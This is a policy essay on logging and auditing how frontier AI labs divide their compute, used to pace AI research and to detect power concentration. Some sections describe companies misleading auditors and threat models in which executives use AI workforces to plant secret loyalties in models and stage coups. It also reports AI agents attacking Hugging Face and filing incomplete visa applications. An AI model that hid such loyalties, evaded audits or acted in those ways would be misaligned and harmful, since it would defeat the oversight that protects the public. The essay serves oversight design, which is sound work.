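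The invented shares are fairly close to a real company's. Anthropic's stock-market filing covers the first half of 2026, when its compute cost $8.95 billion. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, at most 27% of that sum went to serving customers and at least 66% to training, research and internal use. These are shares of spending, not chip-hours, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving.

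### What the company would publish

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a disclosure every two weeks. The 29-day training run from the earlier calculation would span at least three of them, so a large change in research compute could become visible before the run ended. Each disclosure would report the shares, explain how the company produced and audited them, list discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and estimate the error rate.

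It would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, which the company would pick at random in proportion to their compute. A project with twice as much compute would have twice the chance of selection on each draw. If a tenth of the compute labelled as non-capabilities really belonged to capabilities work, 30 independent draws would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project:

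1 − (1 − 0.1)^30 ≈ 0.96

If only 2% was in the wrong category, the chance of catching an error would be 45% for one disclosure and 97% over six. These figures assume that a reader would recognise the error from a short description, which is optimistic for frontier research.

False disclosures have to carry a penalty, and Dean and Larsen would start by making the disclosures part of a company's safety framework under California's SB 53. That law caps penalties at $1 million per violation. If a court counted each false disclosure separately, 26 in a year would cost a company at most $26 million, which is a tiny fraction of Anthropic's compute bill.

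Dean and Larsen therefore want to move the disclosures to a channel with greater liability as soon as possible, such as financial reports or a dedicated regulation. Financial reports would cover the companies unevenly at first. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said it won't happen in 2026.

Liability can't remove every risk. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that executives might deceive the public, or that employees might conspire without the leadership's knowledge. They also worry about Goodharting, in which people improve a measured number without achieving what it is supposed to represent. This can happen without any intent to deceive. They still expect companies to check their own records more carefully, because a chief executive and board would want to be sure they weren't publishing something false. That seems plausible for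 honest mistakes and for misconduct further down the company, but such checks offer much less protection when the chief executive is misusing the compute.

### How accurate the shares could be

In the last step, a third-party auditor verifies the disclosure. Lifland divides this into two tasks. The auditor confirms that the compute it can see follows the declared allocation, and uses compute accounting to make sure the company isn't using any other compute.

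Limits on the auditor's access could easily become a problem. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI agreed in November to let four outside organisations assess the safety of its models, but it can choose which staff Apollo Research, one of the four, may speak to. An auditor who faced similar restrictions when checking compute shares would struggle to tell whether a company had left anything out.

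Dean and Larsen list ways a company could mislead an auditor under their own baseline method, and conclude that the method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company that only has to report its compute shares has some reason to make them look better, but they worry that a company under a cap has a much stronger motive, because every GPU-hour it can label as something else becomes available for research. The baseline method may therefore be adequate only until limits begin.

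According to the 2026 proposal, additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure. This figure comes from an argument about what better auditing could achieve, and nobody has measured it. Companies had not yet set up verified disclosures when the proposal appeared, so there was no working system to test it on. The closest experimental result comes from Kimpson, Baker and Graham, who used power readings to bound hidden computation at 0.059 times declared capacity in the best case, but they didn't test for workloads placed in the wrong category.

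A trial could provide better evidence. A company and a referee could agree to mislabel a known amount of compute in a test copy of the log, and an auditor who didn't know the amount could try to find it. Until someone runs such a trial, 6% is best read as a target.

Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the rule. If it means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that declares 20% for capabilities research might really be using 26%, or 30% more than it declared. This would weaken a cap, but the cap would still greatly reduce research at a company that had been using 66%. The same error is far too large for a check meant to rule out a single training run. Six percent of OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 is about 105,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about four weeks at 40% of rated speed.

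### Why nearly every form of pacing would need the log

Lifland argues that almost any pacing measure short of switching off the chips depends on verified compute allocation. This is obvious for a cap on research compute, but it also applies to a rule that only requires safeguards, such as better monitoring of AI agents. Such a rule needs a penalty for companies without the safeguards. If the penalty is a ban on large training runs, someone has to check that the company isn't carrying one out in any of its data centres. An auditor may also need the log to confirm that the company hasn't turned the safeguards off on some of its chips.

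The same reasoning applies to a rival proposal from OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants labs to agree on limits based on log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token in a fixed body of text. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, a lab could go beyond a limit only after reaching a specific milestone in safety monitoring. A regulator could test one model against such a limit without any record of compute shares. But it would also need to know that the lab had no better model it hadn't submitted, which requires an account of what the chips have been training.

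"Nearly every" is probably right for a company that might cheat, but cheaper methods may sometimes be enough. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested that employee interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify a minimum share of compute for customers if the government imposed harsh penalties, though it still preferred auditors with extensive access. Lifland says he has medium confidence in the argument for VCAD.

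### Software overhang

Limiting only training runs can also create what Lifland calls a software overhang, a stock of improved methods that a company has discovered but not yet used. Researchers can keep looking for better algorithms during a delay because they do much of that work in experiments far smaller than a frontier run. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, then after a two-year ban on large runs, a company could get as much from 10^26 FLOP as it would previously have got from 4 × 10^26. Its next model could therefore improve on its last by much more than usual.

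Lifland warns that in the meantime China could steal the unused methods, or they could spread to other developers. He therefore wants to slow software research as well as training, which means restricting the compute used for thousands of experiments, and a threshold for individual runs can't do that. The Effective Altruism Forum post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* also favours a cap on internal R&D compute over six-month training pauses, taxes on tokens and bans on new data centres.

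Restricting research has its own overhang problem. Under an earlier AI Futures plan, the United States and China would agree to pause software progress from about 2030 while the supply of chips continued to grow. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticises this plan using the AI Futures estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion (a very rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability) about five times as fast. Compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times faster, so a process that would have lasted a year could take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster and could take less than a day.

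A domestic cap would create the same risk on a smaller scale. If the example company raised capabilities research from 20% back to 66% of its compute, that research would have 3.3 times as much compute almost overnight. On the same estimate, research might progress 2.3 times as fast. The AI Futures Project accepts that an international agreement would leave a lot of compute ready for a fast takeoff, but considers the danger less important for domestic pacing, which would probably not last as long. Frequent disclosures would at least let outsiders see the change within weeks.

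### Starting before any limit

Lifland wants disclosures to start soon because he thinks companies should begin pacing as soon as possible. The August proposal was more cautious. Its writers were confident that aggressive pacing would be worthwhile once AI had fully automated software engineering, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They disagreed about whether it would already be worthwhile in 2026, but all wanted to try a moderate version immediately.

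The proposal gave practical reasons for not waiting until AI reached a threshold. A government that plans to act at a threshold might change its mind, or might not agree that AI had passed it until AI had passed a more dangerous one. Companies and regulators also need practice with the details. A government that wasn't ready to impose limits could set up the verification alone, in effect requiring companies to log their compute use without capping it.

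IFP, a Washington think tank, prefers to act later. It stresses the possible benefits of faster AI progress, such as economic growth and new cures, and favours reallocating resources only once automated AI research passes a threshold. This is a reason to delay reallocating compute, but not necessarily to delay logging its use. A company that starts its log on the day it crosses the threshold would have to build the database, agree on the categories and train the auditors when mistakes would do the most harm.

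People who worry about competition with China may resist logging because they see it as a step towards slowing down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. It concludes that restrictions on compute or automated research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. Logging itself takes some effort but doesn't otherwise slow anyone down.

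### Which research counts as capabilities work

Deciding what to count as capabilities research is the hardest part of the scheme. Better methods for understanding a model can make it safer and help engineers make it more capable. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capabilities work, and thinks a regulator would find it very difficult to distinguish the two because it knows less than the company does.

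Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, admit that no definition can measure exactly which work improves capabilities. They look for one that experts can apply consistently and that slows progress even if companies reframe their work to avoid it. They reject counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work, although this would meet both tests, because it would leave no room for safety research or for customer use of the models, which spreads power and information about what the models can do. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress, and they would ignore activities that use very little compute.

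The proposal favours over-counting capabilities compute, which makes sense under a cap. But a lab with a large safety programme might have to put much of it in the capabilities category and appear more reckless than it is. Over-counting would also discourage safety research on companies' newest models, the research most likely to affect capabilities.

Publication could reduce the need for fine distinctions about what counts as safety research. Under the August proposal, companies would by default publish the results and code of the safety research that counted towards their minimum share. A company that used this compute to improve its models would be funding improvements that its competitors could also use. But a lab that had to publish its code might keep its production systems out of the research, making the results less relevant to real models. The AI Futures Project would therefore start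 with a minimum of about 5%, let researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold sensitive details, and raise the minimum to about 25% if the arrangement worked. The November scheme applies a much weaker version of the same idea through its 30 project descriptions.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, illustrates how much the distinction matters with an economic model of a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. If the probability of catastrophe is 75% when the lab develops at full speed, moving compute from customers to early safety research lowers it to 51%. That is within one percentage point of the result under the best tested rule that also cuts capability research. The probabilities are assumptions, so the size of the reduction is only illustrative. Gan also finds that committing to fixed shares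 before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside unless that research also advances capabilities. If safety and capability research overlap heavily, as the AI Futures Project expects, a regulator has good reason to check carefully what a lab counts as safety research and not rely on the label.

### Cost and customers' privacy

Job records are cheap to store but more expensive to read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators had about 1,300 agent transcripts, some with millions of tokens, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence. Spending that much on every fortnightly disclosure would come to about $10 million a year, less than 0.1% of what Anthropic spends on compute.

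A routine audit would involve much more evidence, though. Meta's larger research cluster alone receives about 100,000 jobs in two weeks, so auditors would have to read the largest jobs closely and sample the rest. They would also depend on AI for much of the reading, which makes the reliability of the classification a bigger worry than the price. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, wrote in a passage quoted by Mother Jones that the AI agents doing the analysis there often produced outputs that lacked key details or were wrong.

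Privacy is harder to resolve. If a customer has a no-retention agreement, Dean and Larsen would leave that customer's transcripts out of the log. The rest of the entry is usually enough to estimate how much compute served outside customers, but auditors would have less evidence of what the work was for.

Even a log entry without text can be revealing. A sudden rise in a law firm's use of a model might suggest that it was working on a large merger. For customers with no agreement to keep text out of the log, it would include the conversations themselves. The AI Futures Project suggests that AI auditors could protect privacy because a company can shut them down and wipe their memories after an inspection. Customers would then have to trust that the memories had been wiped. An allocation disclosure needs only totals, so a simpler protection would be to check most entries by token count and open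 transcripts only for a small random sample.

### Trade secrets and the labs' own figures

Fortnightly figures would reveal more to competitors than the quarterly or delayed summaries discussed earlier. A jump in the capabilities share might show that a lab had begun a major training run. The project descriptions are less sensitive because they cover only work with minimal effect on capabilities. A description of an unreleased product could still help a rival, though. Auditors with the same access as employees would see far more, and the company would have to trust them to keep it confidential.

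Labs have nevertheless begun to publish figures they used to keep secret. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* appeared in September, two months before VCAD, and includes compute allocation among three measures it offers to the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute from 13 to 20 July, and R&D driven by AI took about 12%. If R&D used two thirds of Anthropic's total compute, as the filing suggests for the first half of the year, safety work accounted for about 4% of the total, which happens to match the non-capabilities share in Dean and Larsen's example.

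Anthropic's snapshot is a useful start, but it covers one week and was published two months after that week. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams and have them monitor such measures. If the evaluators check the compute figures regularly, the result would be quite close to VCAD, although Anthropic could stop publishing at any time without a law requiring it to continue.

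OpenAI disclosed a different secret in November, when Pachocki published the log-perplexity of its models. The score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model, with lower scores meaning better predictions. He acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. Hindustan Times notes that labs use different training data and divide text into tokens differently, so their scores may be hard to compare. The measure may also miss improvements from later stages of training. Compute shares are also hard to define, but they cover those later stages.

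### Antitrust law

Companies could face antitrust liability if they used the disclosures to slow down together. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that an agreement to slow down might violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement among competitors whose only purpose is to restrict output as illegal *per se*, which means they don't weigh its benefits. The firm thinks even a compelling safety justification would be unlikely to save such an agreement. If the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh its benefits for competition against the harm.

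The wording and structure of an agreement can therefore determine whether it is lawful. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow capability development collectively with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers some joint research, would give only partial protection. The firm recommends involving the government and possibly asking Congress for an exemption.

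A company can log its compute and publish the shares without agreeing anything with its rivals. Competition law becomes a concern if several labs agree that each will publish a figure and keep it below 20%. Even separate disclosures could make informal coordination easier, because each lab could see whether the others had slowed down. Supporters of pacing want that reassurance, but competition authorities have reason to be wary of it. Voluntary schemes are the most exposed to this problem. If a law set any limit and required every large developer to keep the log, the companies would not need to agree on either.

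## Starting the duty when AI automates AI research

A lab can pull ahead by having AI systems do its research, and training thresholds largely miss this. Several proposals from 2026 therefore focus disclosure on how far a lab has automated its own research and development (R&D).

Suppose AI agents at one lab run 1,000 experiments in a year, each using 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the American thresholds. Together the experiments use about 690 million GPU-hours, ten times as much as a 10^26 run but only 4.5% of what OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 could supply in a year. If the experiments produce methods that get four times as much from each FLOP, the lab can train its next model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and match what 3.6 × 10^26 would have achieved before, without any run crossing the thresholds. The agents' work of writing code and choosing experiments is inference, so it doesn't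 count as training.

The labs best placed to automate AI research have probably trained models above 10^26 FLOP already, so a law with that threshold would still cover them. But the date a lab first trained a model that large is weak evidence of when its research began to speed up.

### Preparing now and restricting later

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, argues in detail for preparing early but delaying restrictions in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* (August 2026). It finds good evidence that automation is advancing, but mixed evidence that automation is accelerating AI progress overall. In one project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. Yet Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August. Leaders at OpenAI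 and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, while a simple METR forecast predicts that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

The Institute for Progress says automated research could widen the gap between the models a lab uses internally and those it offers the public. A lab with far better private models might gain great economic power, or an advantage in fields such as hacking and persuasion. The institute calls these risks speculative, but notes that companies have often sought and used imbalances of power to cause widespread harm.

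It would ask companies to publish information voluntarily, including how they divide their compute among the main stages of training, other research and serving customers, and how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people. They would also publish how often staff review AI work and how far internal models outperform public ones. The gap between internal and public models would be a more direct sign than a chip count of exclusive access, in which only a few people can use the most capable systems.

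It recommends narrower legal duties. Congress would require disclosure about risk management, incidents and the documents that describe how a company wants its models to behave, and would protect whistleblowers. Several bills already contain parts of this. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, much like the summaries California receives under SB 53.

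The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced a month earlier, comes closer to a trigger based on automation. It would require a report on an internal model that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. The scope of this requirement would depend heavily on how officials read it, because a company might argue that a model hadn't acted "unprompted" if staff had told it to automate their research.

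The Institute for Progress proposes five tests for any policy adopted in the near term:

- It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if the fears about automated research prove wrong.
- It doesn't systematically disadvantage more cautious labs and countries.
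- It doesn't create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

A duty to keep a compute log does fairly well on these tests. It needn't slow customers' use of AI, basic job records are cheap, and the records would be useful even if research automation stalled, for instance to check a promise like OpenAI's 20%. The log fails a strict reading of the targeting test, because auditors can't rule out hidden workloads without entries for the harmless ones. But recording an activity burdens developers much less than restricting it would.

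Voluntary publication is arguably less fair to cautious labs than a compulsory rule. A lab that publishes its compute breakdown gives useful information to competitors that publish nothing, whereas a compulsory rule would put them all in the same position. A better reason to avoid a mandate is that a regulator with a constant view of every lab's research could misuse it to favour some companies and put pressure on others. That risk is smaller if the company keeps the log and the regulator needs grounds to ask for it.

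The restrictions would come later, if at all. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would start by writing guidelines that set risk thresholds, specify how much human oversight automated research needs, and include a plan for moving researchers and compute to other work. If a lab passed a threshold, the government would consider steering resources towards safety research, society's defences against AI risks, or wider use of existing models. The Institute for Progress does not claim that automation already justifies this. Fist and colleagues, who wrote a shorter version of the recommendations, say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides.

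Separating preparation from restriction is sensible, but here it leaves companies in control of the evidence. Someone has to find out that a lab has passed the threshold, and the lab is allowed to keep private the compute breakdown that would help. A lab approaching the threshold would have good reason to stop publishing. The plan partly addresses this by having CAISI place staff inside the labs, but those staff would need records to examine. A compulsory log would not have to wait for new verification technology, since the Institute for Progress thinks the threat of legal action may already be enough for domestic enforcement.

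### Quarterly filings on automated research

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint released in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would make some of this information compulsory. It would cover a developer that has trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A run of that size costs more than $100 million in chip time alone, so the spending test would rarely exempt a developer that completed one within the year. Unlike California's revenue test, the spending test would include a well-funded lab with no products.

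Every quarter, the developer would report the share of compute that went to autonomous work in each of four categories of AI research. If automation changed materially between reports, the developer would have to file another within four business days of discovering the change. The group modelled this on the reports that public companies send to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers could also estimate how many hours of researchers' work the AI had done, but only to supplement figures an auditor can check.

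The filings would also describe human review. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants to know whether people can intervene before a lab uses an AI system's output, and whether they can still assess that output properly given its volume and speed. Developers would report what share of the output they examine. Suppose agents produce 10,000 changes to a lab's code each week and staff examine 500 of them, or 5%. If the agents' output rises tenfold and staff still examine 500, the share falls to 0.5%.

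Developers would file confidentially with a federal regulator, which could be the Commerce Department or several agencies. The regulator would publish aggregate reports, and developers would publish summaries covering only safety, evaluation and oversight. Developers would have to keep internal records that the regulator, or a private verifier working under its authority, could inspect. They would face penalties for failing to keep these records or for knowingly making false statements, but not for correcting an error in good faith or disclosing something unwelcome.

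This comes close to requiring a compute log, because a company can't measure how much compute it used for autonomous research unless it labels its workloads. However, a company's duty to report under the blueprint still depends largely on training size, even though automation determines what the report must cover. The lab in the opening example could therefore avoid filing if it had never trained a model above the threshold. Americans for Responsible Innovation acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy, and wants the regulator to review the threshold regularly and eventually adopt a definition based on capability.

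The group returned to the subject in October with a framework that would require firms to tell the federal government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Under the August version, the public would still learn little about which lab was gaining a lead. That version's list of risks includes dangerous weapons, hacking, automated research, manipulation and loss of control, but not a lab's leaders using a model to gain power.

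### Opening the research itself

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues for going much further. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she supports "total research transparency", which the AI Futures Project proposed as part of Plan A, its US–China agreement. Roughly, everyone could see whatever a lab's researchers can see, including training code and experimental results, and run any experiment they can run. Model weights and customers' data would remain protected.

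Her argument draws on METR's work on its Frontier Risk Report, which assessed the risk of AI companies losing control of their models. Every question in METR's questionnaire to the companies needed an obvious connection to that risk. METR could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people can't read, but not for a detailed description of how a company trained its models. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact them. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss all the information. When a wider range of experts joined the discussion, they raised many points the group hadn't considered.

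A logging law has a milder version of this problem, since legislators have to choose which fields to log before anyone knows which will matter. Under total transparency, a scientist could notice something odd without having asked about it in advance. Researchers at rival labs could also point out conduct that technically complied with a rule but broke its spirit.

Cotra adds that total transparency would make it much harder for a company to insert secret loyalties (hidden dispositions to serve one person or group) into AI systems that governments and armies may depend on. A compute log might show a suspicious training run, but people who could read the code and data would have a better chance of noticing what the run taught the model. They would still see only what the lab's ordinary researchers see, so a chief executive with a few trusted engineers could keep a run off the shared systems.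 Compute accounting might also miss the run if it was small.

She calls the idea "a very tall order". Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would have to surrender much of its lead over China. She therefore expects a more limited system based on outside auditing, and is especially keen on assessments by evaluators who work inside the labs. If a log already existed when those evaluators arrived, they could look back at work from before their visit.

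### What the labs' own figures would have triggered

A legal threshold for research automation needs a measure, and there isn't an agreed one. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company's plan for a federal law, says that today's systems show early signs of recursive self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the plan relies on metrics for recursive self-improvement that do not yet exist, and says the plan's missing methods will take years to develop. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that experts also disagree about what is happening now, with some seeing the early stages of a self-improvement loop and others seeing people use new tools in fairly ordinary ways.

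Anthropic and OpenAI have nevertheless published their own measures. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude, its AI model, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" here means working under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

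Legislators could turn these figures into several thresholds, all of which sound reasonable. The 20% levels below are hypothetical.

| Possible threshold | Published figure | Passed by September 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| AI leads 20% of research work | 26% at Anthropic in August | Yes |
| AI-driven work uses 20% of research compute | About 12% at Anthropic in one week of July | Not on that figure |
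| AI can do research tasks of a few days under direction | OpenAI says its system can | Yes, if OpenAI is right |
| AI completes most research tasks of four to eight hours without human help | Over half of OpenAI's successful tasks needed intervention | No |

The figures for work and compute are a few weeks apart, so growth in that time could explain part of the gap. They also measure different things. An agent that leads a project to tidy up code uses little compute, while one large experiment designed by a person can use a great deal. Neither measure shows how much the AI's contribution speeds up progress.

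Labs could also influence whether they cross the threshold. If the duty began when AI led 20% of research, a lab could have an employee approve each project and count the employee as its leader. Compute shares are harder to manipulate because an auditor can compare them with job records, though someone still has to decide which jobs were autonomous. Like a training threshold, both thresholds are also circular, because a regulator needs much of the log to check whether a lab has to keep one.

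Waiting for full automation would avoid some borderline cases but start the duty far too late. OpenAI describes fully autonomous recursive self-improvement as AI systems independently driving successive generations of AI. By then, most of the decisions an investigator would want to understand might already have been made, many of them by AI systems.

### Now, at a threshold, or after an incident

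The best starting point depends on how much a needless log would cost and how much a late one would miss.

| Start of the duty | Cost if the fear is wrong | Loss if the duty comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Staff time, audits and a sensitive database that turn out to be unnecessary | Little, apart from fields that nobody thought to include |
| At a measured level of automation | Low, though labs still have to measure automation | Records from before the threshold and from the months it takes to build the log |
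| After an incident | Almost nothing unless an incident occurs | Records of the incident and of the decisions that led to it |

Suppose logging and auditing cost a lab $20 million a year. If automated research proved harmless after three years, the lab would have spent $60 million, about a third of one percent of Anthropic's annual compute spending at its rate for the first half of 2026. To justify that cost on financial grounds alone, the records would have to reduce the chance of a $1 billion disaster by six percentage points over the three years, or of a $10 billion disaster by 0.6 points. It doesn't seem unreasonable to hope for the smaller reduction, but nobody has measured the effect. The calculation also leaves out the risk that someone steals the records or that officials misuse them.

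A threshold saves some of that money but risks starting the log too late. Anthropic's index rose by about 25 percentage points in six months. Suppose it kept rising at that rate and the law required a log from the day it reached 10%. If the company needed six months to label its workloads and train its staff, the log would begin when AI was leading about 35% of its research, and the company would have no proper record of the change the threshold was meant to catch.

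Americans for Responsible Innovation gives another reason to start early: human oversight shrinks as automation grows. While engineers still choose the experiments, they can explain what a job was for and correct a wrong label. Once agents launch most of the jobs, a lab that hasn't linked agents to their work may be unable to reconstruct who wanted each job done.

The federal government seems closest to acting after an incident. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that a presidential task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is considering mandatory reporting for AI developers. Clayton gave the example of Anthropic agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that the task force is also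 meant to develop ways for labs to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that its charter includes the question of whether to require these warnings by law.

The task force has 120 days, so its recommendations are due around February 2027. A logging duty that began the day they arrived would still start about nine months after the visa tests did. Legislation could take longer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported in mid-October that Congress had yet to pass a federal AI law and was out of session until after the midterm elections.

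After an incident, legislators may accept a logging duty that they would have rejected before, and the incident also shows which records were missing. But a quiet concentration of power may produce no incident. If a lab's private models pull a year ahead of everyone else's, the lab has no breach to report, and its leaders have no reason to draw attention to the gap.

The balance therefore favours requiring labs with large fleets of chips to start a basic log now, and adding the more expensive requirements as automation grows. The basic log would record the model, the chip-hours, who or what launched each job, and whether an agent was working on its own. Detailed review of agents' output could start small and grow with the share of work they lead. Because the log would already exist, a dispute over the threshold would affect only how closely people checked the work. If automation stalled,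 the extra reviews would never begin, and Congress could let the basic duty lapse under a sunset clause like the nine-year one in Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint.

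## How logs might limit a lab leadership that seeks power

Automating AI research also removes people who might object to what a lab is doing. An engineer can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist, so a chief executive who needs hundreds of engineers has to keep most of them willing to cooperate. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group, or even one person, could seize power illegitimately by relying on advanced AI in place of human supporters. They consider leaders of AI projects among the people most likely to attempt such a coup, along with heads of state and military officials.

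In one scenario, a chief executive tells the AI systems that do a lab's research to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. No other human at the company has to know. Each generation passes this loyalty on to the next, until an army deploys models that will help him take over. Nearly every step of this plan uses chips, so a complete compute log would contain some trace of it, though it is much less certain that anyone would recognise it.

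### How a leader could manage without supporters

An AI system with a singular loyalty openly follows the orders of one person or a small group. A lab might build one even if nobody is planning a coup. In an example from Davidson and colleagues, a lab creates a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits, but management successfully argues that these would harm productivity. Inserting a hidden loyalty into the next model may not be illegal, so the system would help with it.

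A secret loyalty, by contrast, is hidden. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* restricts the term to loyalties that someone caused intentionally, which excludes faults that arise accidentally in training. The model might act only after a particular signal, or it might look for chances in every conversation to help the person it serves. In 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, because it took a lot of technical work. An AI workforce that obeys only the chief executive could do that work.

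Senior leaders are less likely to have exclusive access to a lab's most capable systems while many researchers need those systems for their jobs. If AI replaces the researchers, only senior leaders may still have access, and a chief executive could demand to use the models without monitoring. Leaders who control the chips can also assign themselves more computing power and get better results than their colleagues from the same model. Davidson and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 model improved from about 20% to about 80% on a mathematics exam as it used more compute to answer.

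These routes to power reinforce each other. In a longer scenario, the head of a centralised US government project gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. A private AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and he orders his AI workforce to do it. Outside testers fail to detect the secret loyalty because the project's technology is far ahead of theirs. The armed forces deploy the systems, and eventually combat robots surround the White House on his orders.

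### Who uses AI, for what and with how much compute

Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to share who is using AI systems, for what, and with how much compute, so that others can notice illegitimate behaviour and act. For high-stakes uses such as AI research, trusted outsiders would receive the details and the public a redacted version. Those with access would include a significant number of the lab's employees, government officials, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as independent auditors.

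They also recommend that labs log internal use of AI and review it for attempts to get round security or insert secret loyalties. Reviewers would need to know each user's role because looking for weaknesses in software, for example, is normal for a security engineer but odd for a finance director. Some misuse also becomes apparent only over many sessions.

A log can show whose instructions a lab's AI systems have been following, though not whom they would obey in a crisis. This requires linking each agent's job to whatever started it, as in Dean and Larsen's scheme, so that an auditor can trace the work to a person. Suppose that in January the instructions of 300 people account for half of a lab's internal compute, and that by December three people account for the same share. Ordinary automation could explain the change, but an auditor would still learn that the staff had become a much weaker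 check on those three.

Counting agents would be less useful. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August 2026. A few hundred agents with a private purpose would be easy to miss among them.

Pistillo and colleagues want labs to report how much compute agents can allocate to experiments without human approval, and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task, since a company-wide average could hide it. They are worried about misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, rather than ambitious executives. But the compute figure would matter for executives too, because a leader could give a group of agents a large budget once and never approve an individual job again. The log would need to record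 who granted the budget.

Exclusive access should be the easiest of these dangers to detect. If four people used a lab's newest model in two weeks and 2,000 used the previous one, a log that names the model and the user would show it. Whoever reads the log would also want to know how much compute each person used, since o1 performed better with more compute. Versions without safeguards need a separate check, and Davidson and colleagues suggest making them available only through an interface that logs their use, or requiring several people's permission. A chief executive could still work through an assistant's account, so the log's reliability depends on how well the lab checks who is using each account.

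A secret loyalty leaves the least helpful evidence in the log. The log would contain the training job that created the loyalty, but that job might look exactly like legitimate work, or be legitimate work with a small addition to the data.

### What two weeks of records could reveal

Take a lab with one million H100-equivalents, somewhat fewer than Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2025. Over two weeks, the interval that Dean and Larsen suggest between disclosures, the fleet can supply:

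1,000,000 chips × 336 hours = 336 million GPU-hours.

If the chief executive reserves 100,000 chips for a private AI workforce, those chips use 33.6 million GPU-hours, or 10% of the total. The workforce could be very large. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second. At 40% of their rated speed, 100,000 H100s do 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second. If AI systems were as efficient as the brain, that would be enough for 400 to 4 million workers, who could work around the clock.

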